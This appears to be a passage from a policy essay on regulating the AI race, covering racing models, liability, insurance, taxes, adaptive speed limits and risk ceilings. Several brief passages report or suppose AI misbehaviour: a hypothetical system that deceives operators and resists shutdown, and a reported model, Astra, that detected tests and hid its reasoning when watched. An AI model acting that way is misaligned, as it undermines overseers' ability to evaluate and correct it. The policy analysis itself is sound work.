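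In other models, companies can restrain themselves under some conditions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can see each other's progress and respond to it, whereas teams in the 2013 model choose only once. When the hazard is low compared with the profits from better technology, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When the hazard is high, each wants to stop as long as the other stops too. In that case, if both firms are known to be rational and each can see at once when the other stops, they stop before the danger grows much further. If they learn of a stop too slowly, or each thinks its rival is likely to race whatever happens, they may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. Seeing a rival's current decisions can therefore slow a race, even if knowing its skill speeds one up.

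*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds safety research that advances at a steady rate. AI is dangerous only while it is ahead of that research, so firms can avoid all danger by keeping pace with the research. Firms always race if the hazard from going faster is low, keep pace if it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder when firms' progress is hidden, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

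The hazard needed to deter firms from racing can be very high. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Keeping pace with safety research would then halve their growth to 10%. By the paper's formula, two evenly matched firms would both prefer to race unless racing created a constant hazard of more than 10% a year. Jones's planners refuse to use AI at any hazard above about 1.7%. The firms tolerate much more because they would lose only their profits in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the rest of society's losses.

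Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much racing adds to the danger. The model has three companies and borrows a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A single rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would cut the risk to 6%, so racing adds 69 percentage points. If full speed carries only a 25% risk, the same kind of rule cuts it to about 4%, so racing adds 21 points. These figures are illustrative, because Gan assumes the racing speed and its risk instead of estimating them.

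Gan's results suggest that a tax on danger would not solve the whole problem. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the hazard that its research creates for the industry. If each had to count all of it, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. That is still well above 6%, because companies could still win business from each other by being faster. A tax that also covered the lives of everyone outside the industry would be much higher and would presumably slow the companies further.

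Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to respond to one firm's promise of restraint, but Gan finds that they respond only weakly. When one of the three companies almost stops its research into more capable AI, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves.

Competition can even make companies too slow. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a company may wait to see from a rival's release whether the technology is safe. But the model assumes that an unsafe system can be withdrawn before it does more harm, which would be impossible after a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that each side has to join a race. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well.

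These results are theoretical and depend heavily on what rivals can see, how much a winner gains and how high the hazard is. But in nearly all of these models, companies take more risk than they would choose together, at least over some range of hazards. Even the level they would choose together may be far too high for everyone else.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can also go wrong when they have no interest in beating each other. Suppose five of them could each release a technology that would in fact be disastrous. All five want what is best for humanity and study the evidence carefully, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

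1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With ten developers it is 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for the group and is likely to be mistaken.

The group can protect itself by deciding together. If a release needed three of the five developers to judge it safe, a wrong release would happen less than 1% of the time. Alternatively, each developer could set a stricter standard for itself, since its decision to release matters only if the others have held back. To reduce the group's chance of error to 10%, each would have to lower its own to about 2%. The curse is weaker if all five rely on the same tests, since they would then tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, all of them are wrong together 10% of the time.

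The curse also weakens liability, because developers act on their own estimates of the danger. Suppose society puts the chance of a $40 billion accident at 2%, while an optimistic developer puts it at 0.5%. The expected harm is $800 million by society's estimate, but the developer expects to pay $200 million. A court could correct for this by multiplying the damages by four, but it would need to know what the developer believed, and the developer would claim to have had a higher estimate of the risk in order to reduce the multiplier.

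Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that Pigouvian taxes generally fail when developers' beliefs differ from society's and the regulator cannot observe them, whether the tax depends on expected or actual harm. Even if a tax of $800 million on release uses society's estimate, a developer can also try its system on a small number of users first, and its decision about that trial can differ from the one society would make. This is because an optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and the later tax to be low.

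They propose approval in two stages instead. The regulator first either permits the release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the model should be released more widely or withdrawn. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. They compare such trials with the AI company Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model.

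The proposal takes the final decision away from developers. It works best for harms that a trial can reveal and a withdrawal can end, because the second-stage decision would come too late if the trial itself caused a catastrophe. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out races between developers, and it assumes that everyone in society shares one belief about the danger.

### Liability and insurance

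Courts already make companies pay for many of the harms they cause, but victims usually have to show negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult for advanced AI because nobody knows what precautions would be enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if it was careful. A developer would then have a reason to look for new precautions and to delay a system that no known precaution could make safe.

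However, a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and its developer has assets of $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $1 billion, because the victims bear any damage beyond its assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Liability may restrain start-ups least, because they have few assets to lose.

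Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance. Premiums make a developer pay now for damages it might owe later, and an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer's safety work. Compulsory insurance can also keep out companies that no insurer will cover.

But insurers also have limited assets, and they need to estimate how likely a claim is. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. A law requiring more cover than insurers would sell would amount to a ban, while one requiring only what they would sell would leave the worst harms uninsured. The United States took the second approach with nuclear power. It requires plant operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, but limits their total liability to roughly $16 billion.

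Mandatory testing can partly make up for this weakness. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in an earlier version of the work on approval, found that combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the social optimum when testing is cheap, even if developers have limited liability. This combination helps most with harms that appear in tests.

Insurance cannot help after extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim. A developer would lose everything whether it or a rival caused the catastrophe, so the threat of a later payment would not deter it further. That threat therefore cannot serve as the $170 billion fine that would remove the advantage of being first in the earlier example.

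### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes to address this problem by collecting the money earlier. A dangerous AI system might first cause smaller accidents that resemble the feared catastrophe. For example, it might deceive its operators and resist being switched off, but do limited damage before they stop it. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in such cases to reflect the much greater harm the developer risked.

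Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion, but if the deaths occurred, the developer could pay almost none of the $10 trillion in damage. Suppose the same flaw would also cause, on average, two near misses, each with $50 million of damage. If a court adds $500 million to the compensation each time, the developer can expect to pay an extra $1 billion in total, which matches the expected harm from the deaths. This gives it a reason to fix the flaw before releasing the system.

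This is the most promising way to extend liability to harms that no company could pay for, but it gives up much of what makes liability attractive. A court normally only has to measure the damage an accident caused, but after a near miss it has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. A regulator needs the same estimate to set a tax.

American law would have to change as well. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful company whose product turned out to be dangerous would not normally owe them. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. The $500 million in the example is ten times the compensation.

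Large penalties could also lead a developer to hide near misses, or to suppress the small failures that lead to lawsuits without removing the flaw behind them. Investigators and people inside the company would need protection and rewards for reporting failures. If the catastrophe comes without any warning, no developer will pay a penalty.

Even an early payment for extinction risk may be more than companies can afford. At $10 million per life, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected harm of $340 billion, before counting anyone in other countries. If a developer paid that over two near misses, each payment would be $170 billion, enough to bankrupt most developers. Bankruptcy would at least stop that company, but the threat of it gives a developer no more reason to avoid a risk of 1 in 100 than one of 1 in 10,000, since the payment for either would bankrupt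 it.

### Charging in advance

A tax on development avoids the problem of collecting money after a disaster, and the state could spend the revenue on safety. Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, proposes a broader set of incentives that would steer research tax credits towards safety, give credits to consumers who buy safe AI, and penalise developers that break the rules. Credits have the practical advantage that a government can pay for measurable safety work without first estimating the chance of catastrophe.

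In a race, however, companies may respond to safer technology by going faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that all three companies use for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies raise the share they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

The preprint *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) suggests a way to charge developers without forcing them to pay. A regulator would arrange deals in which rival AI companies share computing power, data and some discoveries. Because these deals would speed up development, the regulator would charge a fee equal to the marginal expected damage. It would spend the fee on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Companies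 would take part because the deals would be worth more to them than the fee, and because arranging the deals themselves would cost more.

The plan fails if the safety research it pays for also makes AI more capable. Kapelko shows that once this overlap passes a critical level, arranging more deals cannot make the plan work. In the stricter version of the model, expanding the plan far enough does harm at any overlap above zero. The regulator would therefore have to measure how much each project adds to AI's capabilities, but there is no accepted way to tell in advance which projects make AI safer without making it more powerful.

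The fee is also a problem when the possible damage is extinction. If safety knowledge and the value of AI both grow by 10% a year and companies wait ten years before deployment, Kapelko's formulas imply that two companies would pay the fee only if their combined value exceeded about three quarters of the damage. No two companies are worth close to that when the damage includes everyone's life, so they would decline the deal and go on racing without the regulator.

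## Capping the speed or the risk of AI development

Charging companies for the danger they create restrains only those that can pay, and no company could pay for the loss of everyone's life. A government could instead limit how fast companies develop AI, or how much risk they create in doing so, and stop anyone who tries to exceed the limit.

### Prices and quantities

In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a limit is better than a tax. In his model, the regulator doesn't know exactly how much companies gain from a harmful activity. It can tax each unit of the activity and let companies choose the quantity, or it can fix the quantity. If the regulator had full information, both methods would lead to the same result.

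Suppose extra speed is worth about $10 billion per unit to a company at first, and $1 billion less with each unit it adds. The regulator thinks the true starting value is equally likely to be $9 billion or $11 billion. These figures are invented.

If every unit of speed causes $5 billion of expected harm, a tax of $5 billion per unit leads the company to choose the best speed for society, which is 4 or 6 depending on the company's true gains. A cap at 5 would be one unit too high or too low, which would waste $0.5 billion.

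Now suppose the harm rises steeply, so that an extra unit of speed causes $1 billion of harm at a speed of 4, $5 billion at 5 and $9 billion at 6. The best speed is then 4.8 or 5.2. With the same tax, the company still chooses 4 or 6, and society loses $1.6 billion compared with the best speed. With the cap, it loses only $0.1 billion.

Weitzman's rule is that a limit is better than a tax when the harm from an extra unit rises faster than the company's gain from it falls. Under a tax, a company's speed varies with its profits, and that variation is dangerous when a little more speed does much more harm. A limit therefore suits AI if the danger rises sharply once systems can escape human control. If each further year of AI adds the same hazard, as in Jones's model, the case for a tax is stronger.

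Uncertainty about the harm does not by itself favour a cap over a tax, because both are too lenient if AI turns out to be more dangerous than the regulator thought. A cap does better if profits and danger rise together, which may happen because a more capable system is both more useful and harder to control. In the first example, suppose the same change adds $1 billion per unit to both the company's gain and the harm. The best speed is still 5, which the cap delivers, but a company that pays the tax would speed up to 6 when AI is more dangerous.

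A tax rate that rose with the harm could work better than either a fixed tax or a cap, but the regulator would need to know the harm at every speed of development to set it. Companies in Weitzman's model choose only once, so his comparison leaves out what society might learn along the way and whether it can reverse AI development.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the regulation of a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. People can learn more by using it at a larger scale, which reveals more of its effects, or by waiting, because some evidence appears only with time. Scaling up may commit society to something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits.

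For example, suppose that scaling up AI would bring society a gain of 10 a year if AI is safe and a loss of 30 a year if it is dangerous. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, and a year of research will settle the question. Over two years, society can expect:

- from scaling up at once: 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4
- from waiting a year and scaling up only if AI is safe: 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Society should therefore wait, even though scaling up at once would be better than never doing it. But a company that bears only a third of the harm expects 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 12 from scaling up at once and 8 from waiting, so it scales up at once. A regulator can prevent this by holding the company at its present level for a year and lifting the cap if the research finds that AI is safe.

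Koh and Sanguanmoo call such a rule an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and sets the cap at that level. The cap rises after good news and stays where it is after bad news. Below the cap, the company pays nothing and does as it likes.

The main assumption about the company is that its payoff is a convex transformation of society's. If society's payoff is *v*, the company's is *g*(*v*), where *g*(0) = 0 and *g* always increases and never becomes less steep. Such a company cares more about large gains, relative to large losses, than society does. The company in the example fits this assumption because its gains equal society's and its losses are a third as large. A company whose losses stop at bankruptcy also fits.

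The first theorem covers every scheme of taxes, subsidies and bans that depends on how far the company has scaled up and on what the regulator knows. The company may know more than the regulator, but the regulator can't tell what. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the schemes by how society fares in the worst case over everything the company might be learning, and none does better than the adaptive speed limit. The same holds if the regulator is also unsure of the company's preferences, provided those preferences are convex in the sense above.

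The proof has two parts. First, no scheme can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the speed limit never does worse than that. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, it does what the regulator would have done. If it goes slower, it has seen or expects bad news, and because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, that news should worry society even more.

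In the example, suppose the public research is inconclusive, so after a year the regulator still puts the chance of safety at 80% and lifts the cap. The company goes ahead if it puts the chance above 50%, while society would want at least 75%. If private tests lower the company's estimate to 40%, it stops, as society would want. If the tests lower it to 60%, the company continues even though society would want it to stop. But the regulator would have made the same mistake, because it never saw the tests.

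The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would be at least as good for society against every possible company and better against some. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the guarantee for all convex preferences and all ways of learning. Other rules can give the same guarantee, such as one with the same cap that also pays the company to move closer to it. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payment, because without it the company would be more willing to stop early when it saw bad news.

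This is an advantage for AI policy, since companies have good reason to doubt promises that a government will later regret. But it doesn't protect the limit from a new government with different aims, because the theorem assumes the regulator's preferences stay the same.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the company and the regulator start with the same beliefs. Their result would mostly hold if the company were too optimistic, because a company that overrates its chance of success acts as if it overrated its gains. A cap would still restrain it, whereas a Pigouvian tax generally fails when beliefs differ. Leaving out competition is a more serious problem, because a company with rivals might hold back for reasons society doesn't share, such as letting a competitor test the market first, and a cap cannot make it go faster.

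Above all, the regulator must already know how much society values each level of the technology in both the good case and the bad one. The nine people have no common scale for these values. A regulator who served group A would set the cap at Fast, while one who served group C would set it at Halt, and the theorems would apply equally well to both. The speed limit is therefore a means of enforcement. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to "democratic deliberation" to decide what the limit should be, who sets it and how to monitor it.

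### Limits proposed by AI companies

Some people in the industry have also proposed speed limits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow over time.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants all developers to stay below common limits until researchers can understand and monitor AI systems well enough. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. His plan resembles an adaptive speed limit because the cap would move once researchers' knowledge reached a definite milestone, but he did not say where the cap should start.

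Competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone, and an agreement with its rivals to slow down together may be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that American courts could treat such an agreement as a pact among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions protect such an agreement only in part. These obstacles are a practical reason for the government to set the limit.

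In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the costs, especially if the government regulates badly. If slowing becomes necessary, they would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. Beyond that point, they would give companies incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous work, which is closer to setting a price than a cap.

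### A cap on the risk itself

A speed limit treats careful and careless companies alike. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. If so, it makes sense to limit the danger directly.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a way to do that. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the American government four options:

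- **A pause:** companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so none is left for training new models.
- **Minimum shares:** companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, for example.
- **Older models for research:** companies may use AI to help build new AI only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
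- **A risk ceiling:** independent assessors estimate the existential risk that each company creates, and the government caps it, for example at 1% a month.

The group prefers the risk ceiling if the government can run it well. Under the ceiling, companies could go faster whenever they had strong evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to choose safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient. Under fixed shares, most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less capable, but the group thinks extra time is worth most near the end.

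A cap of 1% a month may sound strict, but the risk accumulates. If a company is at the cap every month for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁸ = 17%

With five companies and independent risks, the exponent becomes 90 and the chance rises to 60%. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Companies at the cap | Over 18 months | Over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 60% |
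| 5 | 60% | 78% |

The AI Futures Project starts from the total risk of an irreversible AI takeover and works out a monthly limit for each company. It supposes that full-speed development would take 18 months to go from the full automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of takeover. Regulation might lower that chance to about 40%, which averages roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The group would set the monthly maximum above this average, because the early months would probably be safer than the later ones. It offers these numbers only as an example.

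The 40% is also an estimate of what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. It does not measure whether people would accept that much risk. In the nine-person example, even group A would prefer Halt to Fast if Fast's risk were above 33%. If the nine chose Slow, and three companies split its 2% risk equally over 18 months, each company could create only about 0.04% risk a month.

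A cap on each company also doesn't limit the total risk, because each new company adds its own allowance. *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, notes that most discussion concerns individual companies, although society accepts their combined risk. A society that has chosen a risk level would therefore do better to set a total for the whole period and divide it among the companies.

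### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

Meeting a risk ceiling could take years, and governments worry about falling behind a rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A government may therefore want to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline that limits the delay.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests whether a risk ceiling and a development deadline can both be met. In the model, an AI developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research into more capable AI, and safety research. An AI system creates danger for as long as it runs, and each step to a more capable system adds further danger. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers.

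Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the one-year lead from the AI Futures Project. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety research, the final AI system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from running. At that rate, a catastrophe would be 94% likely within a month. The test then takes four steps:

1. The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must cut it by at least that factor.
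2. That takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57.
3. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (the inputs are rounded here).
4. Development may take 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus a year of permitted delay.

The required 17.2 months of safety research fit within the 30 months, so the two promises are compatible. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises, because even 30 months spent only on safety research would be too short. A stricter cap requires more research. By the same formula, a cap of exactly 1% a month for each of the three companies would require about 19 months.

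Besides passing the test, the developer must find computing power to build the more capable AI. In Gan's solution, the developer first spends a year on safety research alone, without advancing its AI. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. It can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research.

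| Share of computing power | Full speed | Learning, 12 months | Replay, 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI | 50% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Safety research | 5% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Customers | 45% | 0% | 0% |

Every advance arrives exactly a year late, so the developer meets the deadline. The developer also stays below the ceiling if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. If it is between 57% and 69% as productive, Gan can't offer a policy that works or rule one out.

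At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but the early loss is severe because they receive nothing for the first 30 months. Companies would have to survive those months without revenue from their models, which seems impossible without public money.

A milder version loses less value but depends on safety research being as productive as assumed. The developer learns for seven and a half months and then gives about 39% of its computing power to customers during the replay. The risk is again 8%, and the loss over five years falls to 4.1%, although customers still lose about half the value over the first two years.

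The ceiling alone would not guarantee results this good. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The risk in Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end. Gan notes that capping the total hazard over the whole period would limit the risk directly.

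### When a slower path is more dangerous

Gan compares the ceiling with rules that fix how developers use their computing power. The contrast is the one Weitzman drew between prices and quantities. A ceiling fixes the hazard, so the delay depends on how productive safety research is. If the research is half as productive as assumed, the delay under Gan's version of the ceiling grows from 12 months to 25, and if it is a quarter as productive, the delay grows to 52. Fixed shares of computing power instead set the dates and let the risk vary.

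Fixed shares slow development, which can increase the risk if people don't use the extra time well. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares for customers and safety research stretch development from 18 months to 30. If the safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because society spends longer with dangerous systems. Requiring developers to use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because this rule adds most of its delay near the end of development.

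The best time to slow down is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project would save most of the delay for late in development, when more capable AI could help with safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, an early pause is best. Pausing for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. However, if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to pause is after about nine months, which gives a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. None of these pauses keeps the hazard below Gan's ceiling throughout.

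All these figures are illustrative. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of lead are the judgments of one group of forecasters. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the forecasters' guess that regulation could lower the risk to 40%, treating that regulation as a 12-month pause. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and reports checking all of its output.

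The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is relative to the ceiling. If full-speed development carried a 10% risk instead of 75%, with the same ceiling and equally productive safety research, Gan's formulas would put the final hazard at only about four times the ceiling. Six months of safety research could then bring it down to the ceiling. Gan also reruns the scenario with lower risks, but lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the required productivity doesn't change. The test's numbers are less reliable than its logic, which is that a government promising a ceiling and a deadline is also making a claim about how well safety research works.

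### Who could measure the hazard?

A regulator can enforce a cap on speed by measuring computing power and checking the age of a model. A cap on risk is harder to enforce because the regulator must know the probability of something that has never happened.

The AI Futures Project proposes giving several independent assessors the same access to a company that its employees have. Each would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of the estimates. The group admits that existing assessments fall short of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has published a report on the risks at several companies, but the report contains no numerical estimates.

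Engineers have long estimated the risk of rare accidents in nuclear power and aerospace by tracing the ways a system could fail. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this method for AI. They criticise current methods for testing selectively and relying on unwritten assumptions. Their approach would make an assessor's reasoning easier to check, but the estimate would still depend on probabilities for failures that nobody has observed.

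Testing may also be getting harder. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI's Astra model detected that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. She reports that the testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Under a risk ceiling, the assessors would have had to express that uncertainty as a number.

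If assessors put each company's risk at 1% a month when it is really 3%, three companies would create an 81% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, almost twice the 42% that the cap is supposed to allow.

The AI Futures Project warns that companies would also press assessors for low estimates. A single assessor could also distort the average. Suppose three assessors believe that a company's monthly risk is 0.5%, 0.8% and 0.9%, so it passes a 1% cap on the average. If the third assessor wants to stop the company and reports 5%, the average rises to 2.1% and the company fails. Using the median would prevent this, as it does in a vote, but it would not help if most of the assessors were biased in the same direction.

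The AI Futures Project also worries that a hostile government could use risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes. These estimates are judgments, so bias would be hard to prove. Minimum shares of computing power apply equally to every company, and auditors can check them against records. This is one reason the group would start with the simpler rules and adopt the risk ceiling later.

Someone must also decide where to set the cap. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) collected the views of 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set such thresholds alone.

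## Disagreement about how likely catastrophe is

The assessors who enforce a risk ceiling would have to combine their estimates into one number. Every other way of setting a risk level involves the same step, because real people, unlike the nine in the example, disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

If Slow carries a 2% risk, a planner who adds up the nine people's welfare chooses Fast as long as its risk is below about 14%, so the choice depends on whose estimate the planner believes. Votes reflect both beliefs and interests. A member of group A who puts the risk of Fast at 35% ranks the paths as group B does, and no one can tell from the ballot whether that voter fears AI or has little to gain from it. Under a consent rule, the most frightened person can block a path even if everyone else thinks the fear is groundless. Liability does little to restrain a developer who underestimates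 the danger, and a regulator can't choose a sensible cap without some estimate of the risk.

### How far apart the estimates are

In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament in which AI experts debated with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. In a smaller project, published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI.

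| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| Tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 (fewer than 5,000 people survive) | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
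| Small project, worried group | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Small project, sceptical group | The same | 0.12% |

Some of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first, yet the researchers' median for it was twice as high. But wording can't explain the disagreement in the small project, where the two groups answered the same question and their estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

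These surveys are also several years old, and opinions may have changed as AI has improved. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of AI takeover under full-speed development at 75%, far higher than any of the medians.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Disagreement about facts can be hard to notice because it sometimes leads people to agree on what to do. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. Fighting makes sense only for someone more than 83% sure of winning, and each man is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer the duel, and the Pareto principle implies that society should prefer it too.

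Two countries in an AI race could be in the same position. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a country, losing is worth 0, and a treaty that ends the race is worth 0.6 to each. Each country thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 0.7 from racing and prefers that to the treaty. But their chances of winning can't add up to 140%. If *p* is any shared estimate of the first country's chance, the total from racing is

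*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1

while the treaty yields 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If racing also carried a 10% risk of a catastrophe worth 0 to both, each country would still expect 0.63 and prefer to race, although the total would fall to 0.9. The Pareto principle would then endorse a 10% risk of catastrophe because both sides were overconfident, or at least one of them was.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, agreement based on conflicting beliefs and conflicting aims that offset each other. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their old way of life and are glad of it. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin argues that an outside organisation shouldn't treat their agreement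 as a reason to pay for the bridge. A public that supported fast AI development could be divided in the same way, with some people hoping AI will replace most jobs and others sure it won't.

The same problem can arise when a society chooses a voting rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) considers supporters and opponents of a proposal who each believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them. Both camps back a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it. A society could therefore agree unanimously on how to vote about AI, even though the result could badly surprise half of its members.

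### Why averaging beliefs breaks the Pareto principle

A natural way to handle such cases is to average people's probabilities, add up their utilities and choose the option with the highest expected total, but this can violate the Pareto principle. For the two countries, the average chance of winning is 50%, so this method selects the treaty even though both countries prefer racing.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved that the conflict is general. Suppose each person maximises expected utility using their own probabilities, and society also maximises expected utility and follows every unanimous preference (the Pareto principle). If people's beliefs and values differ enough, society can meet these conditions only by adopting one person's beliefs or one person's values. Under a stronger form of the Pareto principle, it can't meet them at all. Harsanyi's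 theorem avoids this conflict because it assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The example of the two countries shows why. Let *q* be the probability society assigns to country 1 winning, and let *w* and 1 − *w* be the weights it gives to the two countries' welfare.

1. Both countries put country 1's chance somewhere from 30% to 70%. If society respects their agreement on matters where they want the same thing, *q* must lie in that range too.
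2. Now imagine many possible treaties, each worth the same amount to both countries. Both would rather race than sign any treaty worth less than 0.7, so society must also prefer racing to all of those treaties. This requires *wq* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*) to be at least 0.7.
3. That expression is an average of *q* and 1 − *q*, and neither can exceed 0.7. It reaches 0.7 only if *q* is 70% and *w* is 1, or if *q* is 30% and *w* is 0.

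Society must therefore accept one country's beliefs and ignore the other country's welfare. The argument uses the Pareto principle twice, once where the countries agree for the same reason and once where their agreement is spurious. Mongin notes that the general proof does the same and fails if the principle no longer covers cases of spurious agreement.

### Restricting the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that society satisfies this restricted principle exactly when its probabilities are a weighted combination of people's probabilities and its utility is a weighted combination of their utilities. The average that led to the treaty has this form. They claim only that the duellists' agreement is no argument for the duel, not that society should forbid it.

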